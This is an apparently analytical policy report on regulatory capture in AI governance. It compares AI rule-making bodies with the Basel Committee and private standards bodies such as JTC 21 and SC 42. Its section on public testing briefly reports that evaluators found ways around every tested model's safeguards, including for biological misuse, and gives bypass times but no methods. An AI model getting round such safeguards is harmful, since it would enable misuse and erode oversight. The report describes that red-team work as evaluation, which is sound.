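Suppose an AI body publishes a draft with 20 clauses and receives objections to eight of them. If it then rewords two clauses but changes the substance of none, the consultation probably either came too late or drew poor objections. An assessor has to read the objections to find out which. Large banks' early access to the committee is part of the wider problem of some groups reaching rule-makers before others.

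Lall argues that timing matters much less if a well-informed legislature must approve the result, because the losers can still persuade legislators to reject it. None of the five AI bodies has to send its texts to national parliaments for ratification. A late consultation in any of them would therefore be hard to correct.

### Choosing a forum because it is closed

The checklist scores each body separately, so it doesn't show what happens when an issue moves between them. A developer that fears an open debate on outside testing could ask its government to discuss testing only in the US–China dialogue. The UN would still score eight points while spending its sessions on training courses and translation tools.

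Governments have other reasons to prefer informal or closed forums. Verdier (2014) argues that the choice depends on the kind of harm. If the harm falls only on other countries, as when one country pollutes another's river, states want a treaty, because no victim can stop it alone. If the harm also occurs at home, each state has its own reason to reduce it, and international cooperation tends to be informal and a by-product of domestic policy. AI incidents look more like the second case, since an agent that breaks into computers abroad could also break into computers at home. So informal AI forums would be unsurprising even if no company had lobbied for them.

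Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls the idea that states choose informal bodies to suit new global problems "weak and incomplete". He writes that case studies have shown it is plausible, but that nobody had tested it rigorously. So an assessor cannot assume that an informal forum was the best design for the problem.

The American preference for discussing AI with China alone has a simpler explanation than capture. Chatham House points out that the United States has withdrawn from climate accords, human rights systems and the World Health Organization. A government that leaves so many multilateral agreements and bodies would probably prefer two-party talks whatever its AI companies wanted. The companies may benefit greatly from this preference, but there is no evidence that they caused it.

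Better evidence would come from the history of a particular issue. An assessor can find out which forums were available, who proposed moving the issue, and how the draft changed afterwards. If developers objected to a draft in an open body, and their government then took the subject to a closed one and came back with a weaker text, the choice of forum deserves serious investigation. If the subject was in the closed forum from the start, the history is much weaker evidence.

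A smaller forum can also be better for the public. A few countries with advanced AI developers might agree on testing much sooner than the whole UN. The public is worse off only if the smaller group leaves out people who would have changed the result.

### When secrecy is necessary

Some AI discussions should be closed. If the institutes find that a model can be tricked into helping attack a power grid, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the fault would help attackers. Model weights are confidential for similar reasons. A network that properly protected such information would lose points on the checklist for doing so.

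Developers can abuse this argument because they also have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. Someone who is not allowed to see a test result may be unable to tell whether the developer is withholding it because it is dangerous or because it is unflattering.

One way to separate the two is to look at what the body keeps secret. Publishing instructions for an attack is dangerous, but it is almost never dangerous to publish a meeting's agenda, which companies attended, who paid for the travel and how members voted. The Basel Committee's missing records were of this second kind, and the security of the banking system did not depend on keeping attendance secret.

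A network could also withhold a vulnerability for 90 days while the developer fixes it and then publish the finding, as computer security researchers often do. Some information will never be safe to release, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. An independent reviewer with access to this material could check that the body is using secrecy for the stated purpose. The G7 scheme has a weaker version of this, since the OECD may ask companies for supporting information that it does not publish. However, OECD staff do not verify reports, so this may do little to improve oversight.

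Where security is involved, an assessor should score the openness of the process and the content separately. A low content score is acceptable if there is a good reason for it, but a low process score needs a reason other than protecting sensitive information such as weapons details or passwords.

### Whether small technical bodies decide better

Many people think openness makes international rules worse. IPSP (2025), an international group of social scientists, describes a common view that experts governing across borders are better than governments at coordinating solutions to cross-border problems, partly because they share good practice. On this view, governments are often held up by bureaucracy, even when they are not corrupt or beholden to special interests.

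A small rule-making group has several advantages for AI. Whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen is a technical question, and a vote among 193 states would not improve the answer. A small group can also use confidential material and revise its methods within weeks when a new model appears. Its decisions are also harder to block. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of vetoing a strict clause. The clause would survive about 90% of the time in a group of ten, but only about 14% of the time among 193 members. Real vetoes are not independent, so the true gap may be smaller, but the clause would still be more likely to survive in the small group.

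One objection to small technical bodies, in line with Woods and Mattli's warning about technical experts, is that an industry can reach them more easily. The Basel Committee of 1999 to 2004 was nearly what supporters of such bodies recommend. It was small and expert, and its members came from agencies independent of their governments, but this did not insulate it from banks. Lall finds that its accord met none of its three objectives, the first of which was to keep overall capital in the banking system at least as high as before.

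But the Basel Committee was also small and closed when it wrote the 1988 accord, and capital in the banking system rose sharply after that accord took effect. Lall attributes the increase partly to American regulators who wanted to defend their banks against Japanese competition, so expert detachment was not the only cause. Still, the same kind of institution produced one accord that raised capital and another that was set to lower it. Closed technical bodies have a higher risk of capture, but a low openness score does not prove that a body has been captured.

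The argument for small bodies is strongest for measurement and weakest for deciding how much danger people should accept. A laboratory can estimate how often a model helps with an attack, but it cannot work out whether cheaper medical advice in Kenya is worth a slightly higher risk of a pandemic everywhere. The people who would bear that risk have a claim to be heard. The network of AI institutes mostly does measurement, so its closed meetings are easier to defend than they would be if it set limits on models.

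The separation is not perfect, because choosing what to measure affects which rules governments consider. If the institutes test whether models help with biological weapons but never whether they help with mass surveillance, governments that rely on their results will have data to justify limiting only the first danger.

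## Checking who holds the expertise and who arrives first

An institute that tests frontier models needs people who know how the models work, and most of those people work for the developers. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, which internal tests went badly and what a safeguard would cost. To write a workable rule, officials have to get much of this information from the companies the rule will bind.

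Officials often have good reason to listen to developers. Suppose they plan to require developers to finish a certain safety test within five days of training a model, and a developer tells them that the test takes three weeks. If that is true, they should extend the deadline. If the test takes four days, the developer has gained more than two weeks with a claim the officials could not check. The final text would be the same in both cases, so an assessor has to find out what the officials could have known without the developer.

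### When officials gain by staying quiet

Sometimes officials do learn the truth and keep it to themselves. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a company knows how efficient it is, an agency sometimes finds out, and a legislature knows only what the agency reports. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it found nothing. Because agencies often do find nothing, the legislature can't tell when the agency is hiding evidence.

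An efficient company profits from this ignorance because it gets terms meant for an inefficient one. Suppose a government compensates a developer for a safeguard that costs $200 million, and the developer claims it costs $500 million. The agency's silence is then worth $300 million to the developer. Favours such as a later job are a wasteful way to pay an official, but even if each dollar the developer spends is worth only 20 cents to the official, the developer can offer up to $60 million in value.

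The legislature could outbid the developer by paying the agency for every disclosure, but that would be expensive. Laffont and Tirole concluded that it should also lower the stakes, for example by paying companies closer to their recorded costs. Companies would then have less reason to be efficient, but also less to hide. If the stake fell from $300 million to $50 million, the developer could offer at most $10 million in value.

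They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature not knowing something. For example, an agency can hide a bad test result to help a developer, but it can't invent one to help a campaign group.

In AI, the favour could be continued access to models. A public institute that publishes an embarrassing result may have to wait longer for the next model, and outsiders would struggle to tell a suppressed result from a test the institute never ran. No public evidence shows that any institute has suppressed a result to keep its access. But the capture model implies that an institute with better tests also has more results worth suppressing, so it should commit in advance to what it will publish.

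### Information capture and cultural capture

The American law professor Wendy Wagner described a different problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), in which companies overwhelm an agency with information. US agencies risk losing in court if they ignore a relevant comment on a draft rule, but companies can send as much material as they like. At 30 pages an hour, one official would need ten working weeks to read forty 300-page submissions once. Groups with small staffs drop out, and the companies that produced the material largely decide what the agency discusses.

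Much of the contact happens before an agency publishes its proposals. In a later study of about 90 American rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry had well over a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency during this period as public-interest groups did.

No court makes the G7 or an AI summit respond to comments, so companies have less to gain there from submitting large numbers of them. The greater risk is that companies withhold or select information, which officials can reduce by producing their own estimates. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for the world's largest banks, estimated that a two-point rise in capital requirements would cut output in the main rich economies by 3.1% by 2015. The Basel Committee's study put the loss at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Yet Lall argues in *Timing as a source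 of regulatory influence* that the committee still rejected a significant increase. The minimum for the safest kind of capital rose from 2% to 4.5%, under stricter definitions, so some readers would call the outcome a partial success.

James Kwak, another American law professor, suggests why officials might side with an industry even when they have the facts. In his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, he describes cultural capture, which works through three things:

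- Identity: officials more readily accept the views of people whom they see as belonging to their own group.
- Status: they defer to people whom they think of as more successful or more intelligent.
- Relationships: they give more weight to people whom they know and will meet again.

Cultural capture doesn't require dishonesty. An AI official who used to work for a developer, admires its researchers and sees them at conferences may sincerely find their arguments better. The arguments may also be better, which is the difficulty Engstrom raised. An assessor can look for cases where officials heard the same argument from a company and from an outsider, and check whether they acted only on the company's version. Such cases are rare, so cultural capture will usually remain a suspicion.

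### How early access shapes a rule

Lall's technical elite network theory connects expertise to the content of a rule in five steps:

1. The subject is so complex that only a few people, mostly at the largest companies, know enough to help write the rules.
2. Officials therefore talk to these people often outside formal negotiations, and form an informal social network with them.
3. Members of the network hear about new rules before anyone else does. Officials also invite them onto advisory panels, borrow their staff and ask them to study what a rule would cost.
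4. Officials spend months or years turning an early proposal into a detailed draft. Scrapping it would waste that work, and some of the experts who helped write it lobbied for it in the first place.
5. Officials who answer to no electorate have little reason to block the draft late in the process for the sake of people whom it harms.

Lall expects informal social networks to form in almost any field where rule-makers need expertise that only a few companies have. He gives information technology as an example, and frontier AI fits even better. His networks draw members from several countries and leave out most companies in each, whereas some other scholars expect countries with well-organised national standards bodies to arrive first.

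The last two steps apply less clearly to AI. Governments take part directly in the AI summits and can refuse to sign, whereas the Basel Committee consisted of independent regulators. But summit pledges need no ratification, so by Lall's reasoning arriving early still matters.

### How banks' own models entered Basel II

The IIF had several personal links to the Basel Committee. Peter Cooke, the committee's longest-serving chairman, co-founded the IIF. In March 1995 a later chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to start a confidential discussion of regulation. William McDonough, who chaired most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend of Dallara's. Before negotiations on the new accord began, the IIF set up a group to advise the committee on it.

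By November 1997 the IIF was pressing the committee to recognise banks' own measurements of risk. Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" in 1998, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The IIF published a technical report in February 2000, and by mid-2000 the committee's working group was developing the idea with the IIF's help. Smaller banks learned of it from the second draft, in 2001. The vice-president of an American association of community banks told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone".

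Lall also tests rival explanations. If American power had decided the outcome, the accord should have favoured American banks in general, but members of Congress complained that it put small American banks at risk. If banks had won by threatening to move abroad, they would have needed somewhere with looser rules to go, but more than 100 countries had adopted the previous accord. The sequence of meetings and drafts fits his own explanation better than either.

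Other parts of the same history fit less well with the idea that early proposals get locked in. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard way to calculate the capital banks need to cover losses from changes in market prices. The IIF objected, and in 1995 the committee accepted banks' own models instead, although in a test these had produced very different results for the same portfolio. In September 2001 the committee dropped a proposed charge for credit derivatives, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, after lobbying by the derivatives industry. In both cases officials had written the early proposal and the industry overturned it. Being early probably helped the banks, but these reversals suggest they also had influence that did not depend on timing.

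### What the impact studies measured

Official studies of Basel II's effects are the usual evidence for what large banks gained from it. In the fourth study, QIS-4, 26 American institutions estimated their capital requirements under the new rules. *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), by the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, reports that their total minimum capital would fall by 15.5%, and that half of the institutions expected a fall of at least 26%. For a bank that had to hold $50 billion, a 15.5% cut would free $7.75 billion.

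The agencies warned that the estimates were rough. Banks had used limited data, supervisors had not checked the submissions, and a strong economy made loans look safer. The agencies could not say whether the study overstated or understated the capital the finished rules would require.

Lall cites a 26.7% fall in required capital and a 1.7% rise, both from the fifth study, QIS-5. The full results, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006), show that the two figures describe different groups of banks. The G10 here means the 13 mostly rich countries on the committee.

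| Banks | Advanced use of own models | Standard approach | Approach they were likely to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large international banks, G10 | −7.1% | +1.7% | −6.8% |
| Smaller banks, G10 | −26.7% | −1.3% | −11.3% |
| Smaller banks outside the G10 and Europe | −1.0% | +38.2% | +19.5% |

The 26.7% fall is based on data from only 12 smaller banks. The 1.7% rise was for large banks, none of which planned to use the standard approach. These figures therefore don't show large banks gaining while small ones lose. In the study, smaller G10 banks expected a larger cut than large ones. The sample probably favoured better-equipped small banks, since 70% of them planned to use a simpler version of the models approach, and it did not include the American community banks that had complained.

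A better measure compares the same banks under different approaches. For large G10 banks, the simpler version of the models approach required 13.3% less capital than the standard approach, and the advanced version required 5.1% less than the simpler one. Together, the two reductions come to nearly 18%, if the two comparisons cover similar banks. Recognising banks' own models was therefore worth a lot to the banks that could use them.

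The last row supports the developing countries' complaint more strongly than Lall's figures do. Smaller banks in countries such as India, Indonesia and Peru faced a large increase. But some of those countries had chosen stricter versions of the standard approach, and the committee warned that the results might not represent all countries outside the G10.

The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, reported that all the American regulators agreed the QIS-4 results were "unacceptable". They planned to keep a separate limit on how much banks could borrow, whatever the banks' models showed, and the United States later applied only some of the rules, and only to some of its banks. So national authorities could still undo part of what the banks had won internationally.

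### When access fails to become influence

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews with participants to study the same negotiations and reached a more cautious conclusion. He agrees that bank lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Basel Committee, but finds that they often failed to change the rules. When they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter.

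Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), gives some reasons. It compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries, and found that disagreement among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. Success required several conditions at once, and that combination was fragile. An AI developer with excellent access could likewise fail if chip makers or open-weight developers lobbied against it.

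Counting wins and losses gives a similar result. The political economist Goldbach recorded which proposals entered Basel II. In one of his counts, transnational banks got 17 proposals accepted and 26 rejected, a success rate of 40%. The Basel Committee's own rate was 62% and American regulators' was 50%. A minor reporting rule counts as much as the recognition of internal models, so the banks could have lost most of their proposals and still won the one worth billions.

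*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) covers Basel III as well, using leaked records of regulators' positions in the Basel Committee. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks' views made no difference, even where small banks together had more of the market. The effect was strongest among regulators who had worked for large banks. That fits an informal network or cultural capture, though people who already share the banks' views may also be more likely to work for them.

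Haselmann and colleagues found that 11 of the 30 issues they examined were diluted or delayed after the committee had published its proposals. They attribute this to the committee's need for unanimity. If the work already put into drafting made proposals almost impossible to change, as Lall claims, there should have been few such cases. It may be more accurate to say that late changes are hard for groups without allies on the committee.

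The industry did not always succeed in Basel III either. *When Does Finance Win* (Commain, 2022) compared 29 issues and found that European financial lobbies needed strong collective action and favourable circumstances outside their control to succeed. The committee also adopted some demanding new tools that the industry strongly opposed.

### Tracing capability thresholds

The theory can be tried on one AI provision. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers explain these thresholds in documents known as safety frameworks. The idea moved from company policy into law in about two years:

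| Date | Text | Who wrote it | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company, with advice from the non-profit now called METR | Anthropic sets the levels and promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| October 2023 | The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | Officials, before the Bletchley summit | Recommends that developers adopt such policies |
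| December 2023 and May 2024 | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | The companies | Each company sets its own levels |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit | The British and South Korean governments, with 16 companies | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk and publishes a framework |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Signatories set their own risk levels, but must cover four listed risks and report to EU officials |
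| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | The state legislature | Large developers publish frameworks with thresholds that they choose, and must follow them |

Much of this fits Lall's steps. In 2023, few people outside the developers could have said which abilities were worth testing. The British government asked the companies to publish their policies before Bletchley, and Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Officials and developers also had personal ties. The British institute hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the research centre where METR began.

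The rule about who decides has lasted. In all six texts the developer chooses the thresholds, much as Basel II let banks estimate their own risk. The developer can also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause letting it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In some other industries, governments set the limit themselves. Britain's workplace safety regulator, for instance, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a large industrial site may impose on a member of the public. Ministers at Seoul promised to work on shared thresholds for AI, but the summits have not produced any.

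Other facts fit less well. METR, which developed the idea with Anthropic, is a non-profit that wanted stronger safeguards, so the first movers were not only companies. Officials also used a different kind of threshold in the EU's AI Act, which applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Companies had reportedly tried to raise that amount. The EU code also goes beyond the companies' frameworks in some respects, such as normally requiring outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign it. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the consultation on the code, although the developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

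Officials may have left the thresholds to developers because nobody knew where to set them. A government that had chosen a precise level in 2023 could easily have chosen a useless one. If the benchmark is preventing serious harm, a developer's own threshold is better than none, so the evidence so far supports at most a finding of weak capture. It shows early access and borrowed wording, but not that companies kept governments from setting stricter thresholds.

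### What would count against the theory

An assessor should decide in advance which findings would weaken an explanation based on early access, because a complex rule almost always contains some words that a company wrote first. For capability thresholds, the following would be awkward for it:

- Groups that joined late got the substance of a threshold changed, against the wishes of companies that had been there from the start.
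- Officials who had no regular contact with developers reached the same design independently.
- Developers with the closest ties to officials lost on the clauses that cost them most, as some banks did on Basel III.
- Governments replaced the companies' thresholds with their own as soon as they had the staff to set them.

The last of these can be checked over the next few years. If officials were able to set thresholds themselves and still left them to the developers, lack of expertise would no longer explain that choice. Lock-in or simple agreement would then be more likely explanations, and the assessor would need records of who argued for what. Comments filed with the US government are one such record, since they show which evidence officials later cited.

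### Whether public testing has reduced the dependence

Public institutes can weaken the theory's first step by giving officials expertise of their own. The best-known example, Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It also publishes its testing software so that other governments can use it.

Companies had little reason to advertise some of the institute's findings. In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. It also reported progress on one kind of biological misuse, for which finding a way around the safeguards took 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. With results like these, officials can reject a developer's claim that its safeguards are secure and accept a fair claim that they are improving.

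The institute still relies on developers for the models themselves, since no British law obliges a developer to hand one over before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the institute access only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. American testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024, are also voluntary.

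Private evaluators are in a weaker position. METR tests models for several developers and does not accept payment for these evaluations, but it needs access that the companies can refuse. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR said its other reports had not needed such approval. When a company must approve a report, readers cannot know what it would have refused to approve.

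The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not notice at first, shows what pre-release tests can miss. An institute that gets a finished model for two weeks would learn little about how the developer uses its models internally.

Evaluators whom a company hosts in its own offices could see much more, including unreleased models and failed tests. They would also be more exposed to the influences Kwak describes, because they would mix daily with the people whose work they evaluate. An assessor should find out who chose them, who pays them, whether they may publish without approval, and whether the company can remove them. If the company controls all of this, the arrangement may still improve safety, but officials learn little without the company's permission.

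The EU has gone furthest towards compulsory access. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could demand documents and access to general-purpose models from August 2026, run its own evaluations, and fine developers that refuse. The Commission still needs staff who can design the tests and interpret the results, and it has to recruit them from the same small group that developers want to hire. How often it uses these powers, and how many of the tests are its own rather than the developers', would be a fair measure of how much it still depends on the companies.

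## Checking private standard-setting bodies

A government that is short of experts can let outside experts write the rules in a private body. Two committees matter most for AI. SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and IEC, writes international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up its European counterpart, JTC 21, in 2021. JTC 21 is writing the standards that companies will use to comply with much of the EU's AI Act. No parliament votes on either committee's standards, but some of them will have legal effect.

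### How private bodies get public authority

In *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999), Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter argued that a private organisation has authority when it makes the decisions in a field and others accept its right to make them. Governments often encourage this because, as Büthe and Mattli explain in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), regulators lack the expertise and resources for complex and urgent tasks, and common rules make trade easier. ISO and IEC now account for 85% of all international product standards.

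Laws then refer to the standards. If a building code requires wiring to meet the current version of a named standard, whoever revises the standard also changes the code. Trade agreements also give standards legal weight. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A country that wanted a stricter AI test than ISO's might have to defend it in a trade dispute.

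*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) places each regulatory scheme inside a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at its corners. The larger a group's part in running the scheme, the closer the scheme is to that group's corner. A treaty belongs near the state corner and a developer's own safety framework near the firm corner. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, but companies supply many of the experts, so it is probably closer to firms than to states. JTC 21 is closer to the state corner, since the European Commission orders its standards and can reject them.

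Abbott and Snidal think a good standard-setting scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to operate, and that no single group has all four. AI companies have expertise, but they are not independent of the industry. Abbott and Snidal's later article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, describes private schemes as a response to the failure of treaties and intergovernmental organisations to regulate international business. So a private AI standard may exist because governments produced no rules, even if no company pushed them aside.

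### Why early and united countries win

Büthe and Mattli's institutional complementarity theory explains who gets the standard they want when one international body dominates a field. Companies gain from having a common standard but disagree about what it should be.

Suppose European companies use test A and American companies use test B. A common test would be worth $50 million to each side, and switching would cost $20 million. If everyone adopts A, the Europeans gain $50 million and the Americans gain $30 million. If they don't agree, neither side gains. Once A is in the draft, the Americans do better to accept it than to hold out, so the side that joins the drafting first usually gets its own test adopted.

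According to the theory, the side that moves first comes from a country whose standards system informs companies early about international plans and settles their differences at home. Most European countries have one main standards body for products, linked to CEN and CENELEC. The United States has many competing bodies, so American companies tend to learn of new projects later and take several different positions. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, call the resulting advantage "largely accidental" because countries built these systems for domestic reasons.

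ISO and IEC have to keep only minimal records, so two political scientists collected their own evidence. They report in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that they surveyed more than two thousand firms and held over two hundred interviews. The research also covered the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body whose rules companies use in more than a hundred countries. For ISO and IEC, they questioned senior and middle managers in five countries, according to the University of Oxford's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies*.

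They found that conflicts of interest were common, especially between Americans and Europeans, and that governments played little part. European interests tended to prevail in product standards and American interests in accounting, where the American system is better coordinated. Companies saw little difference in technical quality between American and European domestic standards, so quality probably does not explain who won.

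An alternative, market-power account holds that the country with the largest market sets the rules, because companies elsewhere need access to it. That fits American success in accounting standards but not American failure in product standards. However, Europe's combined market is also very large, and European countries have many votes in ISO while the United States has one. Either fact might explain some of Europe's success in product standards, and a survey of managers cannot easily rule that out.

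Lall points out that the theory applies only where countries' standards systems differ in how fragmented they are and a single international body has no serious rival. Lall also notes that it divides winners from losers by country, although companies from the same country often want different things and join the process at different times.

In his own case study, of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), Lall finds that the winners were large accounting firms, which wanted companies to value assets at current market prices. Eight of the board's 14 original members had worked for one of the six largest firms, and the firms also paid for senior managers to work at the board for a year or two. In June 2002 the board published a 337-page draft that allowed companies to value any financial instrument at market prices. European banks objected, and President Jacques Chirac of France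 complained to the head of the European Commission, but the board made only minor changes. Lall notes that continental European capital markets had been as large as those of the English-speaking countries for years, so market power doesn't explain the outcome well. His technical elite network theory, which traces influence to personal ties and early access, explains it better.

AI standards meet neither of Lall's conditions very well. SC 42 has rivals, including JTC 21, the US government's standards agency and the developers' own safety frameworks. Large AI companies also have offices in many countries and can join several national standards bodies at once, so a country that presents a single position early may be repeating what one company told it.

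### Who sits on the AI committees

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asks for more help on data standards and tells readers to get their national body to nominate them. He convenes the committee's working group on data standards, so at least one of its organisers wants more outsiders to join.

Working groups settle the wording by consensus, and their experts speak for themselves or their employers. Consensus does not require unanimity, since members can set aside objections they consider minor. National delegations make the strategic decisions, and the national bodies cast the final vote, in which large countries' votes carry more weight. Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. SC 42 also votes by country, but each country has one vote. An ISO or IEC standard needs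 the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, compiled its own, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) also counted members of the few national committees that publish their lists:

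| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultants | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

The JTC 21 figures are uncertain. The Commission put the actual number of experts at more than 200, and consultants looking for clients may be more likely than civil servants to list their membership on LinkedIn.

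The European Commission has also given conflicting accounts of who takes part. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), it accepted that industry still supplied most of the participants. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check them.

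Part of the difference may come from how consultants are counted. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 54 people worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. Counting all the consultants as independent would put 62% of the list outside industry. That figure would be misleading if AI companies were paying some of the consultants, who do not have to declare their clients publicly.

Counting members gives little indication of who does the work. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the standards and at most five write them. Officers from Microsoft regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but they could help form it. Another expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions at one meeting, then realising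 that they all had the same line manager. Such anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how often this happens, though a former staff member of the European consumer organisation BEUC described the same practice under her own name.

Company employees also hold many of the leading posts in SC 42. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of them represented companies.

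### What taking part costs

Members of national bodies usually pay a fee, and experts generally cover their own travel. Reading drafts and attending meetings takes much more time than most small organisations can spare. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering its members' comments while attending meetings is a full-time job. Another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

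The EU funds some participation by groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average, and ETUC receives €366,000. These grants cover their work on all standards, not only AI, and the groups have no vote in JTC 21.

If an expert's time, travel and fees cost €120,000 a year, a company could place one expert in each of ten countries for €1.2 million, more than three times ETUC's entire grant. That sum would be trivial for a developer that spends billions on computing.

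### How a committee text gains legal effect

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. It states their duties in general terms. For instance, a provider must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. A standard turns such a duty into something a company can follow, in these steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first request for the AI Act in 2023 and revised it in 2025.
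2. JTC 21 writes a draft, and the national bodies open it to public comment.
3. The national bodies vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities then presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the duties it covers.

Lawyers call the last step the presumption of conformity. A company may comply another way, but it would have to show that its method satisfies the Act, so most companies will probably use the standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public must have access to them. When it replied in February 2026, the Commission had not published a reference to any standard for the AI Act.

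These standards do not directly cover frontier models, whose developers can follow the EU's code of practice instead. But the standards can still affect a frontier model used in a recruitment tool, because the tool is a high-risk system. Developers can rely on the code only until a European standard for general-purpose models exists, so a committee like JTC 21 could later write rules for frontier models themselves.

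The Commission can refuse a finished text, but it cannot dictate the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, explaining the law and pointing out problems early.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how a public authority can check private standard-setting bodies. According to an expert who sat on both SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and JTC 21, its European counterpart, large American technology companies pressed JTC 21 to use 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 in SC 42 and also edited the European version. The Commission found the standard unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert thought the ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let companies balance people's rights against profit.

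If the benchmark is preventing serious harm, adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have weakened the rule. Objections from the Commission and other experts prevented this, which is good evidence that the final check is more than a formality. JTC 21 then compared 42001 with the Act line by line. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

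JTC 21 will take other text from SC 42. Its official scope, listed in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption. In late 2024, more than a third of JTC 21's planned standards closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. European standards bodies also have agreements with ISO and IEC that favour using international standards where these suit European law. So companies that joined SC 42 early had a head start in Europe, even if they joined JTC 21 late.

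### Late standards and the EU's delay

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, before the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. JTC 21 missed that date. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and that its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready first. The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, most high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and AI in products such as machinery and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned.

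Companies with high-risk systems gained from this delay. Suppose compliance costs a company €3 million a month. A sixteen-month delay would save it €48 million, far more than the cost of sending several experts to raise objections in every meeting. Companies that help write a standard therefore have a reason to write it slowly if their legal duties don't begin until it is finished.

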